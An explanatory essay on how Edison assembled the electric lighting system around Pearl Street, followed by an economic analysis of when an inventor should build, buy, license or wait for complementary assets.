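Suppose two lamps each use 100 watts, one with a resistance of 100 ohms and the other 1 ohm, and each is supplied through a wire with a resistance of 0.1 ohm.

| | High-resistance lamp | Low-resistance lamp |
| --- | --- | --- |
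| Resistance | 100 ohms | 1 ohm |
| Voltage at the lamp | 100 volts | 10 volts |
| Current | 1 ampere | 10 amperes |
| Power used by the lamp | 100 watts | 100 watts |
| Power lost in the wire | 0.1 watts | 10 watts |

The low-resistance lamp draws ten times the current, so the wire loses a hundred times as much power. Cutting the loss to the same level would require a wire with a hundred times the cross-section, and so a hundred times as much copper. Edison's lamps were close to this example, because Upton allowed an eighth of a horsepower, or about 93 watts, for each lamp in his calculations.

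Most earlier inventors had used low-resistance lamps. In November 1878 Edison's chief assistant, Charles Batchelor, looked at a design by two American rivals, William Sawyer and Albon Man. He concluded in a notebook entry, reproduced by the archive as *Sawyer-Man Light*, that supplying it with current would take "enormous large conductors".

Edison worked some of this out only after he had started. He first chose parallel circuits partly because his early lamps had a regulator that briefly cut each lamp out of the circuit, which in a series circuit would have put out the others too. According to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, he had linked high-resistance lamps with parallel circuits by November 1877, but it is unclear when he saw how much copper the combination would save. His staff clearly understood the saving a year later, but by then he had already promised the newspapers that he would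 build a complete system.

### From platinum to carbon

In September 1878 Edison said he would have the light ready within weeks. He was using platinum, which glows well but melts if it gets slightly too hot, so he added regulators to cut the current in time. He built them from the magnets and switches used in telegraphy, where he had made his name. Dozens of versions flickered, melted or gave too little light.

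The need for high resistance made the problem harder. A short piece of platinum has low resistance, so the staff wound long spirals of very thin wire, which broke when they glowed. Only pumping the air out of the glass bulb helped. Edison hired a glassblower to make better vacuum pumps and keep them working. While the lamp was failing, he had other men design the rest of the system, and by the summer of 1879 they had an unusually efficient dynamo for a high-voltage system.

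In October 1879 Edison turned to carbon. Other inventors had tried it for decades, but it burned away if even a little air remained in the bulb. Edison now had a much better vacuum. On 22 October Batchelor tested a few inches of carbonised cotton thread and measured a resistance of about 100 ohms. EBSCO's *Edison's Incandescent Lamp* quotes a passage from the patent application that claimed 100 to 500 ohms for such a thread in a bulb with a millionth of the normal air pressure.

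Edison later recalled watching one lamp burn for about 45 hours on 21 and 22 October, and electric companies long celebrated the 21st as the day of the invention. Invention & Technology reports that the laboratory records contain no evidence of that lamp. The records do show several weeks of tests, after which Upton wrote home that the new lamp was far cheaper than anyone had hoped. The staff soon replaced the thread filament with a type of card and later with bamboo, which lasted for hundreds of hours.

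Edison spent a year on a material that didn't work, and steady funding from his backers kept the laboratory open long enough for him to try another. But the solution was also easier to find because carbon was a familiar candidate and good vacuum pumps had recently become available.

### Using less copper

The copper network was the most expensive part of the Pearl Street project, even with high-resistance lamps, according to Sulzberger's *Thomas Edison's 1882 Pearl Street Generating Station*. Edison found two more ways to reduce its cost.

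One of Edison's solutions was to divide the network into feeders and mains. If a single pair of wires runs from the station past every customer, the voltage falls along the way and the farthest lamps are dimmest, unless the wires are very thick. Edison ran separate feeder wires from the station to points on the mains, and connected customers only to the mains. The voltage could fall along a feeder without making one customer's lamps dimmer than his neighbour's, so the feeders could be thin.

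The other was the three-wire system, which replaced the two-wire design soon after Pearl Street opened. It joined two 110-volt supplies end to end, giving 220 volts between the two outer wires, with a third wire connected at the midpoint. Each lamp was connected between the middle wire and one of the outer ones, so it still received 110 volts. If both sides had the same number of lamps lit, the middle wire carried no current.

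At 220 volts, the outer wires carry half the current to deliver the same power. By the same rule as before, halving the current cuts the loss to a quarter, so the wires can have four times the resistance, and therefore a quarter of the copper, without losing more power than before. If the two original wires held 100 tons of copper, the outer wires now need 25 tons, and a middle wire of the same thickness adds 12.5 tons. The total is 37.5 tons, a saving of more than 60 per cent.

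### Who paid for the research and the factories

Edison's telegraph inventions had made him valuable to New York financiers before he took up lighting. In October 1878, men associated with the telegraph company Western Union and with J. P. Morgan's bank, Drexel, Morgan & Company, set up the Edison Electric Light Company to pay for his research in return for control of the patents. Edison had no working lamp when he told his European representative on 5 October that William H. Vanderbilt and his friends were about to advance $50,000 for experiments. Watt, by contrast, had a sound idea and a trial engine but waited years for Boulton's money.

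The investors also influenced the research. When the first lamps failed, some of them realised how little Edison knew about electric lighting and pressed him to hire Upton. In mid-1879, after spending tens of thousands of dollars, they insisted on seeing results. The staff showed them low-resistance lamps that lasted a few hours at best.

The Light Company was unwilling to pay for factories. It preferred to license the patents and let others take the risk of manufacturing. Edison responded that if capital was timid, he would supply it himself, and American Heritage quotes him as adding, "The issue is factories or death." He put his own fortune into the works. Samuel Insull, who came from London in 1881 as his private secretary, later said that Edison had risked every penny he had.

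Edison and his associates then created a firm for each part of the system.

| Firm | Role |
| --- | --- |
| Edison Electric Light Company | Paid for research, held the patents and licensed them |
| Edison Lamp Company | Made lamps |
| Edison Machine Works | Made dynamos |
| Electric Tube Company | Made the underground conductors |
| Bergmann & Co. | Made sockets, fixtures, switches and meters |
| Edison Electric Illuminating Company of New York | Built and ran Pearl Street |
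| Edison Company for Isolated Lighting | Sold small plants to single customers |

The Illuminating Company, founded in December 1880 with a million dollars of stock, leased the patents from the Light Company and paid for the station, which spread the cost of the most expensive step among shareholders. Edison took a greater personal risk on the factories, because they had to exist before there was a system that could use their products. According to American Heritage, 133 men at the lamp factory were making a thousand lamps a day in the summer of 1880 that nobody could use yet.

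Edison also had to train workers. Some men in New York had installed telephones or burglar alarms, but none had wired a building for electric light. He opened a night school at his office on Fifth Avenue, where Charles Clarke, an engineer from the laboratory, taught beginners. Edison wrote a manual on wiring because he worried about careless installation.

### Permission, mains and meters

Edison needed the city's consent to dig up the streets, and the gas companies had influence with the Board of Aldermen. *Political Capitalism* describes how he gave the aldermen a two-hour tour of his works, then a meal with so much champagne that they began shouting for speeches. Officials proposed to charge him $1,000 per mile of underground network and 3 per cent of his gross receipts, though gas companies paid neither. The mileage charge would have come to about $15,000 for the roughly fifteen miles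 he laid. According to this account, he won his franchise in April 1881 free of both charges, although Andrew Hargadon and Yellowlees Douglas (2001), in *When Innovations Meet Institutions*, say otherwise. The city also made him pay for inspectors from the Department of Public Works. Edison feared what they might demand, but they did little besides collect their wages on Saturday afternoons.

Digging began in September 1881. The conductors were half-round copper rods inside pipes, with rope to keep them apart and a mixture of beeswax, linseed oil and asphalt as insulation. Frozen ground stopped the work over the winter, and another company laying steam pipes damaged Edison's lines at least once. His crews finished the feeders and mains by late July 1882, except for the connections to 946 buildings.

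Before a building could be connected, the fire insurers' board had to approve its wiring, and the board had only one expert for this work. On opening night Edison could light only a third of the district, partly because the expert had not yet inspected the rest.

Edison also had to invent a way to measure how much electricity each customer used. His electrolytic meter sent a small, fixed share of the current through a solution between two metal plates. The current moved metal from one plate to the other, and the company weighed the plates to work out the bill. Like a gas meter, it let customers pay for what they used without needing to know how the system worked.

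### Making the light familiar

Edison began to advertise before he had anything to sell. His announcement in 1878 made gas shares fall sharply. On New Year's Eve 1879 he opened his laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, to the public, and the railway put on extra trains. Visitors saw 25 lamps in the laboratory, eight in the office and 20 along the street and in nearby houses.

Edison chose the Pearl Street district partly for publicity, since it included Wall Street and the offices of several newspapers, among them the *New York Times*. On opening day he signaled from Morgan's office for the system to start. The next morning the *Times*, which had 52 of the new lamps, praised their light and lack of smell. Its reporter thought nine people out of ten would have noticed only that the light was brighter and steadier than gas, not that it was electric. The company had hung the lamps from bronze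 arms on the paper's existing gas fixtures, and each lamp turned on with a thumbscrew.

Hargadon and Douglas argue that Edison chose this resemblance deliberately and that it helped people accept the new light. In what they call "robust design", an inventor gives a new product enough familiar details that people know at once what it is for, while leaving room for later uses. They point out that Edison copied gas even where it made his work harder. For example, he buried his mains, although telegraph companies hung their wires on poles.

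Other evidence suggests Edison was less attached to imitating gas lighting when doing so cost too much. Nine of the thirteen small-town stations he built in 1883 and 1884 used overhead wires, and the four with underground mains were all in towns of more than 13,000 people. Burying the wires in Manhattan may have been as much a response to crowded streets as an attempt to look like a gas company. The argument that he imitated gas is stronger for the meter, the fixtures and the brightness of the lamp, which customers saw every day.

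Edison also removed the risk of trying the light. In the summer of 1882 his company wrote to every owner and tenant in the district, offering to connect each building with no upfront charge. Customers would later pay for the wiring and connection only if they kept the light. The company did not charge for current until early 1883. Boulton and Watt had similarly reassured doubtful mine owners by asking for payment only when an engine saved coal.

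### What Pearl Street cost and earned

The Illuminating Company spent about $300,000 on the properties, the station and the distribution network. Interest, administration, canvassing and licence fees brought the total to more than half a million dollars, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers. The station had six dynamos. Each weighed nearly thirty tons with its engine and could supply about 1,200 lamps.

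The station could therefore light about 7,200 lamps at once. In 1880 Edison's canvassers had reportedly counted about 18,000 gas jets in the area. On the first day he had about 85 customers with about 400 lamps, though MoneyWeek's *4 September 1882* gives 59 customers at the end of the month. Within a year the station had 513 customers and about 10,000 lamps. Its original dynamos could not light that many at once, so the company relied on customers not switching them all on at the same time.

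The first bill, for $50.44, went to the Ansonia Brass and Copper Company on 18 January 1883. Power Magazine reports lighting bills of $9,102 for November 1883 and says the plant began to make a profit in 1884. At that monthly rate, the station would have taken in about $109,000 a year before paying for coal, wages and repairs. That is a modest return on more than half a million dollars, and much less attractive than Upton's calculations had suggested.

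The station was more impressive as a demonstration. According to Sulzberger, it ran from 1882 until a fire in January 1890 with only one interruption, which lasted three hours, and Edison's men restored the supply eleven days after the fire. The operating company also became the model for local lighting companies elsewhere in the United States.

### What Edison found ready-made

Edison supplied more of the missing pieces than Boulton and Watt had, but he also relied on many things that already existed.

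In 1865 Hermann Sprengel, a chemist working in London, invented a vacuum pump that used falling drops of mercury to trap air and carry it out of a vessel. Edison's glassblower improved on pumps of this kind. Without such pumps, the carbon in the bulb would have burned, as it had for earlier inventors.

The dynamo had also developed over decades. Technics History's *Steam and Electricity, Part 1* traces it from Michael Faraday's experiments in the 1830s to the machines that Werner von Siemens, Zénobe Gramme and others built from the 1860s onwards. Arc lighting had given these inventors a reason to make dynamos practical, and some dynamos were already powering arc lights in lighthouses and shops. Edison adapted his large Pearl Street dynamo, the "Jumbo", from a Siemens design and bought his steam engines and boilers from specialist makers.

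Telegraphy gave Edison skilled assistants and a good understanding of circuits, although it also led him to rely on regulators for too long. Gas gave him a market with known prices and customers who were used to buying light from a central works. Gas lighting itself owed something to earlier system-builders such as Boulton and Watt, whose firm installed fifty gas lamps in a cotton mill near Manchester in 1805 under its engineer William Murdoch.

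Edison was therefore missing several complements at once, but most of them were close to things people could already make, and none needed a new scientific theory. The hardest part was getting them to work together at a price that could compete with gas.

### Did his connections matter more than his design?

The sociologists Patrick McGuire, Mark Granovetter and Michael Schwartz argue that the American electricity industry took its form largely because of the people Edison and his circle knew and the money they could raise. Chung (1997), in *Networks and Governance in Trade Associations*, cites their work for two alternatives to large central stations. A city could have had many small systems, each with its own neighbourhood dynamo, or some companies could have generated power and sold it to separate, locally owned distributors. A research project abstract on Grantome about the same subject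 also says that central stations and private ownership were "not inevitable".

There is good evidence that Edison's connections helped him. He raised research money on his reputation while his lamp still didn't work, and his backers were among his first customers. The financier Henry Villard had a plant installed on his steamship *Columbia* in 1880, and Vanderbilt ordered one for his new mansions. Sawyer also had a carbon lamp and a plan for distributing electricity, but he drank heavily, had a violent temper, and could not keep partners or funding. Comparing the two men doesn't show what Edison would have achieved without rich friends, though, because Sawyer's lamp also had a low resistance and would have needed far more copper.

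Edison's financiers are a weaker explanation for the central station, because they were not eager to build many. The Light Company was content to collect fees from small private plants. Edison paid for the factories, and later for a department to build more stations, largely because his backers would not. The Thomson-Houston Electric Company, one of his main rivals, also succeeded with central stations, but it started from a different business network. *The Coordination of Business Organization and Technological Innovation within the Firm* (Carlson, 1995) describes how shoe manufacturers in Lynn, Massachusetts, set up the company in 1882. Carlson credits its vice-president, Charles Coffin, who had run a shoe firm, with perfecting the business of selling equipment to central stations.

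So Edison's connections probably explain why he progressed further and faster than other lamp inventors, but they don't show that the industry would have stayed small and local without him.

### Private plants and small-town stations

Some of Edison's customers, including factories, hotels and rich households, asked for isolated plants instead of the central-station system he had designed. In an isolated plant, a dynamo on the premises supplied only that building. By May 1883 his companies had 330 isolated plants in operation but hardly any central stations. The customer bought the plant outright, and the seller needed no franchise or street mains.

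Isolated plants had drawbacks for the buyer. At Vanderbilt's mansion, two wires touched metallic thread in the silk wall covering and started a fire during a trial. The fire soon went out, but when Mrs Vanderbilt learned that there was a boiler in the cellar, she refused to live above it, and the family had the plant removed. A few years later the mansions took current from Edison's second New York station. Carlson adds that few firms both needed artificial light and could afford an engine and dynamo, whereas a central station could spread those costs over many customers.

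Edison had expected local investors to see Pearl Street and build their own stations. Few did, because they doubted the business would pay. So in May 1883 he set up the Thomas A. Edison Construction Department with his own money, and told Insull he would drop science and pursue business. His agents helped form local companies. In return for a licence, each company gave up 20 per cent of its stock and 5 per cent in cash, and agreed to buy Edison equipment at 12 per cent above cost.

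The department built thirteen stations in little more than a year. IEEE-USA InSight lists estimated costs for them totaling about $326,000 for 14,300 lamps, or $23 a lamp. Pearl Street had cost about $42 for each lamp it could supply. The comparison slightly favors the newer stations, since Manhattan property was expensive and most small towns accepted overhead wires. But it still suggests that the expensive first system made later ones cheaper.

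| Station | Lamps | Cost | Cost per lamp | Wires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearl Street, New York | 7,200 | $300,000 | $42 | Underground |
| Sunbury, Pennsylvania | 500 | $14,500 | $29 | Overhead |
| Shamokin, Pennsylvania | 1,600 | $30,000 | $19 | Overhead |
| Brockton, Massachusetts | 1,600 | $31,000 | $19 | Underground |
| Fall River, Massachusetts | 1,600 | $41,810 | $26 | Underground |

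Many of the small stations ran into trouble, because Edison's men had built them as cheaply as possible and inexperienced people managed them. In October 1884 the company for isolated lighting took over the work. The number of Edison central stations still grew, from 31 open or under construction in October 1885 to 169 in 1888.

### Alternating current and the loss of control

Edison's system used direct current, which flows in one direction, at the low voltage that lamps needed. This limited how far a station could send power. If the distance doubles, each wire must be twice as long and have twice the cross-section to keep the loss the same, so it needs four times as much copper. A direct-current station could serve a crowded city district but not scattered houses several miles away.

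The remedy was to send power at a high voltage and reduce it near the customer. At ten times the voltage, the same power needs a tenth of the current, so a hundredth as much is lost in the same wire. The same reasoning had led Edison to a high-resistance lamp. A transformer can raise or lower voltage cheaply, but it works only with alternating current, which repeatedly reverses direction. From the mid-1880s, George Westinghouse and others used transformers to sell lighting to customers much farther from the power station. Thomson-Houston also developed an alternating-current system.

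Distance had become the reverse salient of Edison's system, and his rivals dealt with it. He opposed alternating current, arguing mainly that high voltages were dangerous, and his side campaigned for legal limits on them. The danger was real, but Political Capitalism calls his position hypocritical, since engineers kept making the technology safer. Edison also had a business reason to resist, because his factories made direct-current equipment and his engineers had spent years learning to build with it. Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the way such investments make an established system hard to change.

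According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, Hughes thought direct current might have won out over alternating current if engineers had made suitable breakthroughs. But in the 1880s they had no cheap way to change the voltage of a direct current, so a firm that wanted to reach distant customers had a strong reason to switch to alternating current. Direct current lasted for years in dense city centres, where distance mattered less.

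Edison's patents gave him only partial protection. American courts upheld his main lamp patent only in 1891 and 1892, and it expired in 1894. Katznelson and Howells, who examined the later lamp patents, found that competitors had designed commercially successful lamps outside the claims of Edison's patent. They reject the view that the patent gave its owner a dominant share of the lamp market. Gas lighting also improved during this period. The Welsbach mantle, a mesh that glows brightly in a gas flame, was much cheaper than the electric lamp and gave nearly as good a light.

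In 1889 Edison's manufacturing firms merged with the Light Company to form Edison General Electric, which gave outside investors more control. In 1892 Morgan arranged its merger with Thomson-Houston. The new firm, General Electric, dropped Edison's name, and Coffin became its president. Edison had little further part in running it and put much of his energy into trying to extract iron from low-grade ore.

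## When is it better to build the complements than to buy them or wait?

Edison opened factories for lamps and dynamos but bought his steam engines from specialist makers. An inventor who lacks a complement can make it, buy it, license the invention to a firm that already has it, or wait for someone else to supply it. Economists use the term vertical integration for one firm owning successive stages of production and supply instead of buying from others. Vertical integration is expensive, so it pays only if dealing with separate firms would go wrong in some particular way.

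### When nobody will invest first

Suppose a new engine runs on a new fuel. One investor could build the engine factory and another the fuel depots. Each project costs £1 million, and brings in £3 million if the other is also built but nothing if it isn't. The table gives each investor's profit in millions of pounds.

| | Depot investor goes ahead | Depot investor waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory investor goes ahead | Factory 2, depots 2 | Factory −1, depots 0 |
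| Factory investor waits | Factory 0, depots −1 | Factory 0, depots 0 |

An equilibrium is an outcome in which nobody gains by changing only their own decision. Both investors investing is an equilibrium, but so is both waiting, because an investor who moved alone would lose £1 million. A single owner of both projects spends £2 million, receives £6 million and keeps £4 million, without needing to guess what anyone else will do.

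Two investors who trusted each other would make the same £4 million between them. If one thinks the other will go ahead with probability *p*, the expected profit from investing is 3*p* − 1, so investing is worthwhile when *p* is above one third. A contract with a penalty for backing out would often be enough to get both to invest. Common ownership helps most when such a contract is hard to write, either because there are many parties or because nobody can yet say exactly what each should deliver.

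Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, warns that pessimism about complements can be self-fulfilling. He criticises economists for assuming that firms' expectations will somehow converge, since much of the work is secret and firms can't see each other's plans.

### When every part has to be ready

Suppose an invention needs five complements from five firms, and each firm independently has a 0.8 probability of finishing on time. The probability that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

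This discourages even a firm that is certain of its own part. It still depends on the other four, which will all be ready with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. To break even on average, it would have to earn 2.4 times its outlay whenever the project succeeded.

Common ownership lets one manager move money and staff to whichever part is falling behind, although it doesn't make any of the parts easier to produce. If moving resources this way raises each part's probability of success to 0.95, the chance of having all five rises to 0.77. An owner can also work on one part at a time and stop at the first failure. If each part costs £1 million, this reduces the expected cost from £5 million to about £3.4 million. Separate firms would find this harder to arrange because each would prefer to go last.

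Buyers can improve their odds by ordering every part from two suppliers. Each part then arrives with probability 0.96, and all five arrive with probability 0.82. This doubles the cost and works only if each part has two capable suppliers. The 0.33 figure also depends on the delays being unrelated. If a recession would delay all five firms at once, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of getting every part is higher than 0.33.

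### When each seller adds a margin

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed the pricing of complements in 1838. Suppose two goods are useless apart, each has only one seller, and neither costs anything to produce. If the prices are *p*₁ and *p*₂, customers buy 1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂ pairs.

The seller of the first good earns *p*₁(1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂), which is highest when *p*₁ = (1 − *p*₂)/2. The other seller reasons the same way, so both charge 1/3. The pair costs 2/3, and customers buy 1/3 of a unit. A single owner who charges *P* for the pair earns *P*(1 − *P*), which is highest when *P* = 1/2. At that price, customers buy 1/2 of a unit.

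| | One owner | Two separate sellers | Five complements, five sellers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total price | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Quantity sold | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Combined profit | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Separate sellers of complements charge too much because each ignores how its higher price reduces the other's sales. If one company owns both, customers pay less and the business earns more.

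A related problem arises when a monopoly controls a raw material. According to Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, German steelmakers used to buy most of their coal on the open market. When a coal cartel raised prices in the 1890s, they tried to become independent of it, and Stigler says the cartel had constant trouble with customers who wanted to produce their own coal.

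Teece doubts that Cournot's result has much practical importance, because markets rarely settle for long enough to reach these prices. He points out that Intel and Microsoft dominated the supply of processors and operating systems, yet competition among computer makers kept prices down for consumers. That example isn't fully convincing, since competition among computer makers reduces their own margins rather than Intel's or Microsoft's. But Cournot's problem arises only when a monopolist controls each complement, so an inventor who can choose among several suppliers doesn't have to worry about it.

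### Hold-up, and how closely a complement is tied to the invention

Suppose a supplier spends £10 million on a machine that can make only one inventor's part. The inventor has agreed to payments that will leave the supplier £12 million after running costs. Once the machine is installed, the inventor threatens to cancel unless the supplier accepts £7 million instead. The supplier gives in because the machine is worthless for any other job, and loses £3 million. Economists call this hold-up, and a supplier who expects it will refuse to buy the machine.

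The supplier can also demand a higher price if nobody else can make the part and the inventor has already promised the product to customers. The inventor avoids both threats by owning the machine.

In the framework he first published in 1986, Teece divides complementary assets into three kinds according to this risk:

- Generic assets have many uses. A factory can make a new running shoe with ordinary equipment, apart from the moulds for the soles.
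- Specialised assets involve dependence in one direction. Either the asset is of little use without the invention, or the invention is of little use without the asset.
- Co-specialised assets involve dependence in both directions. Mazda's rotary engine needed special repair workshops, and the workshops needed Mazda's cars.

Inventors can safely buy generic assets. For the other kinds, they have to persuade a supplier to take a risk on the invention, which Teece compares to raising venture capital. When Apple wanted parts from Canon's copiers for its first laser printer, it had to commit to paying for a certain number before Canon would take part. Apple carried much of the financial risk but didn't have to learn how to make copiers.

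Teece also distinguishes autonomous from systemic innovations. An autonomous innovation fits into what already exists, like a new disk drive that plugs into an old computer. A systemic innovation works only if several other things change with it, so it is more likely to need co-specialised assets. In *Organizing for innovation*, Chesbrough and Teece therefore caution companies against handing most of their activities to a loose network of partners. In *When is virtual virtuous?*, a summary of their argument, Kippenberger (1997) writes that only large companies have the scale and scope to coordinate complementary innovations.

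The mobile phone industry is a counterexample. A new generation of wireless technology requires new chips, handsets and network equipment, and Teece's own later paper describes how companies such as Qualcomm, Nokia and Ericsson developed them without a common owner by agreeing on shared technical standards. But each generation took more than a decade and billions of dollars of research, and these firms were already large and established. A lone inventor could not easily organise such an effort.

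### Why inventors lose to the owners of complements

Appropriability is how well innovators can keep imitators from taking the profits of an innovation. It is high for Coca-Cola's syrup, whose formula is secret, and low for a mathematical method that anyone can read and use. Rivals can get around many patents at modest cost, so patents help less than people often suppose.

If an invention is easy to copy, most of the profit may go to whoever owns the scarce complement. Heart pacemakers were easy to imitate, for example, so success soon depended on a specialised sales force.

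Teece's main case is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. It was much more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and a reliable repair service. EMI had neither and was slow to see that they mattered. General Electric and Technicare had both, along with experienced sales staff, and they could copy the scanner's essential features once it was on sale. Technicare had overtaken EMI by 1978, and General Electric soon passed them both. In 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and another company took over the struggling EMI. EMI's problems came partly from the missing complements and partly from new federal limits on hospital spending, which had shrunk the market.

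Teece thinks EMI should have found a partner that already had a hospital sales and service network, such as Siemens, rather than build one from nothing.

Winter (2006), in *The Logic of Appropriability*, explains such outcomes as the result of a bargain among everyone whose contribution is needed. Those who could do well without the deal can insist on a larger share. A strong patent lets an inventor veto the deal, though it doesn't entitle him to all the profit. An inventor with only a good idea and a weak patent has little to bargain with, while a firm that owns all the distribution channels can do well even if its patent is worthless.

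Winter also shows that the number of complements matters little if they are all on sale at stable prices. An inventor who needs fifty is then hardly worse off than one who needs two. The difficulty comes from complements that don't exist or are too scarce to meet the new demand.

Teece's framework mainly explains who profits from an invention. EMI, for example, lost its scanner business, although hospitals still got scanners. In 2018 Teece acknowledged that his original paper had "ducked" the question of why so many inventions fail or never reach the market.

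A small share of the profit can be enough to get an invention into use. Suppose an invention costs £5 million to develop and creates £100 million of value. An inventor who keeps only a tenth of that value doubles his money. Inventors may still have good reason to own a complement for profit, even when other firms would supply it.

### Why young industries do more for themselves

Sometimes an inventor has to build the complements because nobody sells them. Stigler observed that young industries are "often strangers to the established economic system". They need unfamiliar materials, so they make their own. They design their own equipment, train their own workers, and persuade customers themselves because no merchant specialises in the product.

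The reason is the size of the market. Suppose a specialist maker of lamp machinery has fixed costs of £100,000 a year. If a single lamp factory buys one machine a year, the price of that machine has to cover the whole £100,000. If fifty factories each buy one, each sale has to cover only £2,000. Specialists therefore appear as the industry grows, and the original firms hand work over to them. If the industry later shrinks, the specialists lose their customers and the surviving firms have to take the work back.

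Stigler's example is the machinery used in American cotton mills. At first each mill built and repaired its machines in its own workshop. The workshops grew into a separate industry, which later dropped sidelines such as locomotives and machine tools. When the cotton market declined in the 1920s, the machinery makers diversified again, into products as far from textiles as refrigerators.

His wider figures are less conclusive, as he admitted. In 1919, 13 per cent of the American manufacturing companies in one survey had plants that supplied one another in sequence, compared with 10 per cent of a somewhat larger group in 1937. But companies with several plants had probably grown by then, so integrated firms may still have accounted for a larger share of output.

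Elberfeld (2002), in *Market size and vertical integration*, found that Stigler's prediction holds when new firms can enter freely and compete, but needs qualifying when entry is restricted. *Entry and Vertical Disintegration* adds that coordination failures can prevent firms from specialising even when it would be efficient. For instance, a supplier may wait to open until customers close their own workshops, while the customers keep them running until the supplier opens.

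Langlois (2003) argues in *The vanishing hand* that giant integrated corporations grew up in the late nineteenth century because production had outgrown what the markets of the time could coordinate, so managers coordinated it until markets and other institutions caught up. If he is right, an inventor today can buy many things that Edison had to organise himself.

### What building everything costs

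A factory or network ties up capital long before it brings in revenue. If the asset is specialised, the owner can't recover much of that money by selling it.

Building everything also gives managers more to coordinate. Stigler thought that coordination gets harder with each function a firm takes on, so firms usually produce more of their main product when they give up another function. In the Lancashire cotton industry in 1911, firms that only spun yarn had 68,055 spindles on average, against 47,634 for firms that also wove cloth. But firms that only wove had fewer looms on average than firms that did both, and Stigler warned against drawing strong conclusions.

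A firm that makes everything also gives up the skill of specialists. A personal computer requires expertise in chips, displays, disk drives, networking and keyboards, and Teece thinks no single company can keep up with all of them.

Building too early can lock in a bad design. De Havilland's Comet was the first jet airliner in commercial service, several years ahead of the Boeing 707, but its early design had technical and commercial flaws. Because de Havilland had already started production and damaged its reputation, it could not switch to the kind of design that made Boeing successful. Teece advises inventors in new industries to keep the design flexible and hold off investing in specialised equipment until they can see what the market will accept.

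IBM avoided most of these costs when it introduced its personal computer in 1981. Its design team had only one year, so it bought standard parts and got the operating system from Microsoft. IBM also published the technical information other companies needed to write software and make accessories. By mid-1983 there were at least 3,000 such products, and IBM had not needed to own the companies that made them or even sign contracts with them. IBM's name overcame the reluctance to invest first by convincing software writers that the machine would sell. An unknown inventor could not have relied on that. The open design also made the computer easy to copy, and IBM later lost its dominance, although Teece believes it still earned a good return.

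### Selling the idea instead

An inventor can sell the idea and leave production to others. Gans and Stern (2003), in *The Product Market and the Market for Ideas*, set out a framework for when start-ups should use markets for technology, where firms trade patents, licences and technical knowledge. Belleflamme (2012), summarising that paper in *Commercialization strategies for start-ups*, says that young firms usually find commercialisation harder than invention, partly because they don't know their markets well. An established firm may have both this market knowledge and the complementary assets.

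A potential partner may steal the idea. Winter describes the underlying problem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in 1962. Buyers want to know what they are paying for, but once they know, they have no reason to pay. A strong patent lets the inventor reveal the idea safely.

Gans, Hsu and Stern tested this reasoning on more than 100 start-ups in *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?* Start-ups were more likely to cooperate with established firms if they had good control of their intellectual property, if they had backing from venture capitalists, who make bargaining easier, or if specialised complements were relatively expensive to control. Teece advises inventors to own specialised assets, but he also says that there is no point in building an asset if imitators can do it faster and more cheaply. He adds that inventors short of cash may have to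 settle for a minority stake, and the complements most valuable to own are often the hardest for a start-up to afford.

*Profiting from enabling technologies?* (Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues, 2021) covers 7,290 inventions from a survey of European inventors. Inventions were about 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to be turned into products in-house when the inventor had access to complementary assets. The strength of legal protection mattered much less. For inventions with narrow uses, a typical increase in protection was associated with about a two-point lower probability of in-house production and, if the inventor lacked complementary assets, about a two-point higher probability of licensing or sale. This suggests firms mostly build on what they already have. But it doesn't prove that the assets caused the choice, since some firms may have acquired them because they already planned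 to make the product.

Owning some complements can also help an inventor who wants to license the invention, because a firm able to make the product itself can bargain harder. Gambardella and colleagues make this point, citing *Markets for Technology*, a 2001 book by Ashish Arora, Andrea Fosfuri and Alfonso Gambardella.

Both strategies are harder for what Teece calls enabling technologies, which have uses in many industries. Lasers are one example, and Gambardella and colleagues also count some artificial intelligence algorithms. No firm can own the complements in every industry, and an inventor may not foresee all the uses a patent should cover.

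Pilkington and Echelon each captured only a small part of the value of an invention that spread widely. Pilkington, a British glassmaker, introduced the float process for making flat glass in 1959, and by 1974 the process had cut production costs by about 75 per cent compared with the older plate-glass method. Pilkington was too small to use it worldwide, so it chose to license the process for 6 per cent of revenue, and most of the benefit went to other manufacturers and their customers. Echelon, a Silicon Valley company, tried to sell its networking technology to every industry that used automation, from buildings to transport. Tens of millions of devices used its standard, but Echelon lacked the complements it needed in each industry and sold itself for $45 million in 2018.

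There are two other ways to profit without building much. An inventor who can foresee which complements will become scarce can buy them as an investment. Teece gives an example from the economist Jack Hirshleifer: Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent his profits on lawsuits against imitators, could have bought land suitable for cotton before its price rose. The other way is to move quickly. Ching, Gans and Stern (2018) argue in *Control Versus Execution* that protecting an idea takes time a start-up could spend getting ahead of its rivals, so each start-up has to decide how to divide its time between the two.

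### When waiting is cheaper

Waiting makes sense if someone else will probably supply the complement soon. Suppose an inventor could develop a missing machine tool for £10 million, and the invention would then earn £4 million a year. If a toolmaker will offer a cheap version in two years, waiting costs £8 million in lost earnings, which is less than building the tool, so the inventor should wait. If the tool is three years away, waiting costs £12 million and the inventor should build it.

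Waiting is a worse choice if the toolmaker might never finish, if a rival might take the market first, or if a patent is running out, as Watt's was in 1774. It is useless if the toolmaker is also waiting for the inventor. The main consideration is whether the toolmaker has other customers who make the tool worth developing. Wilkinson made cannon, so he had a reason to bore cylinders accurately before Watt ordered any.

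### Conditions for building

Inventors should make this decision separately for each complement. Apple designs the iPhone's processor and handset but leaves most of the apps to outside developers. The theory recommends building a complement when all of these conditions hold:

- The invention can't succeed without it, and a cruder substitute won't do.
- Nobody sells it on reasonable terms. If several firms do, the inventor should buy it.
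- Nobody is likely to supply it before the cost of waiting exceeds the cost of building.
- A contract would not persuade anyone else to supply it, because it has little other use or because too many parties would have to commit themselves at once. If a guaranteed order would be enough, that is usually cheaper than a factory.
- People already know how to make it, or are close to knowing. Otherwise the inventor needs research, and owning a factory won't help.
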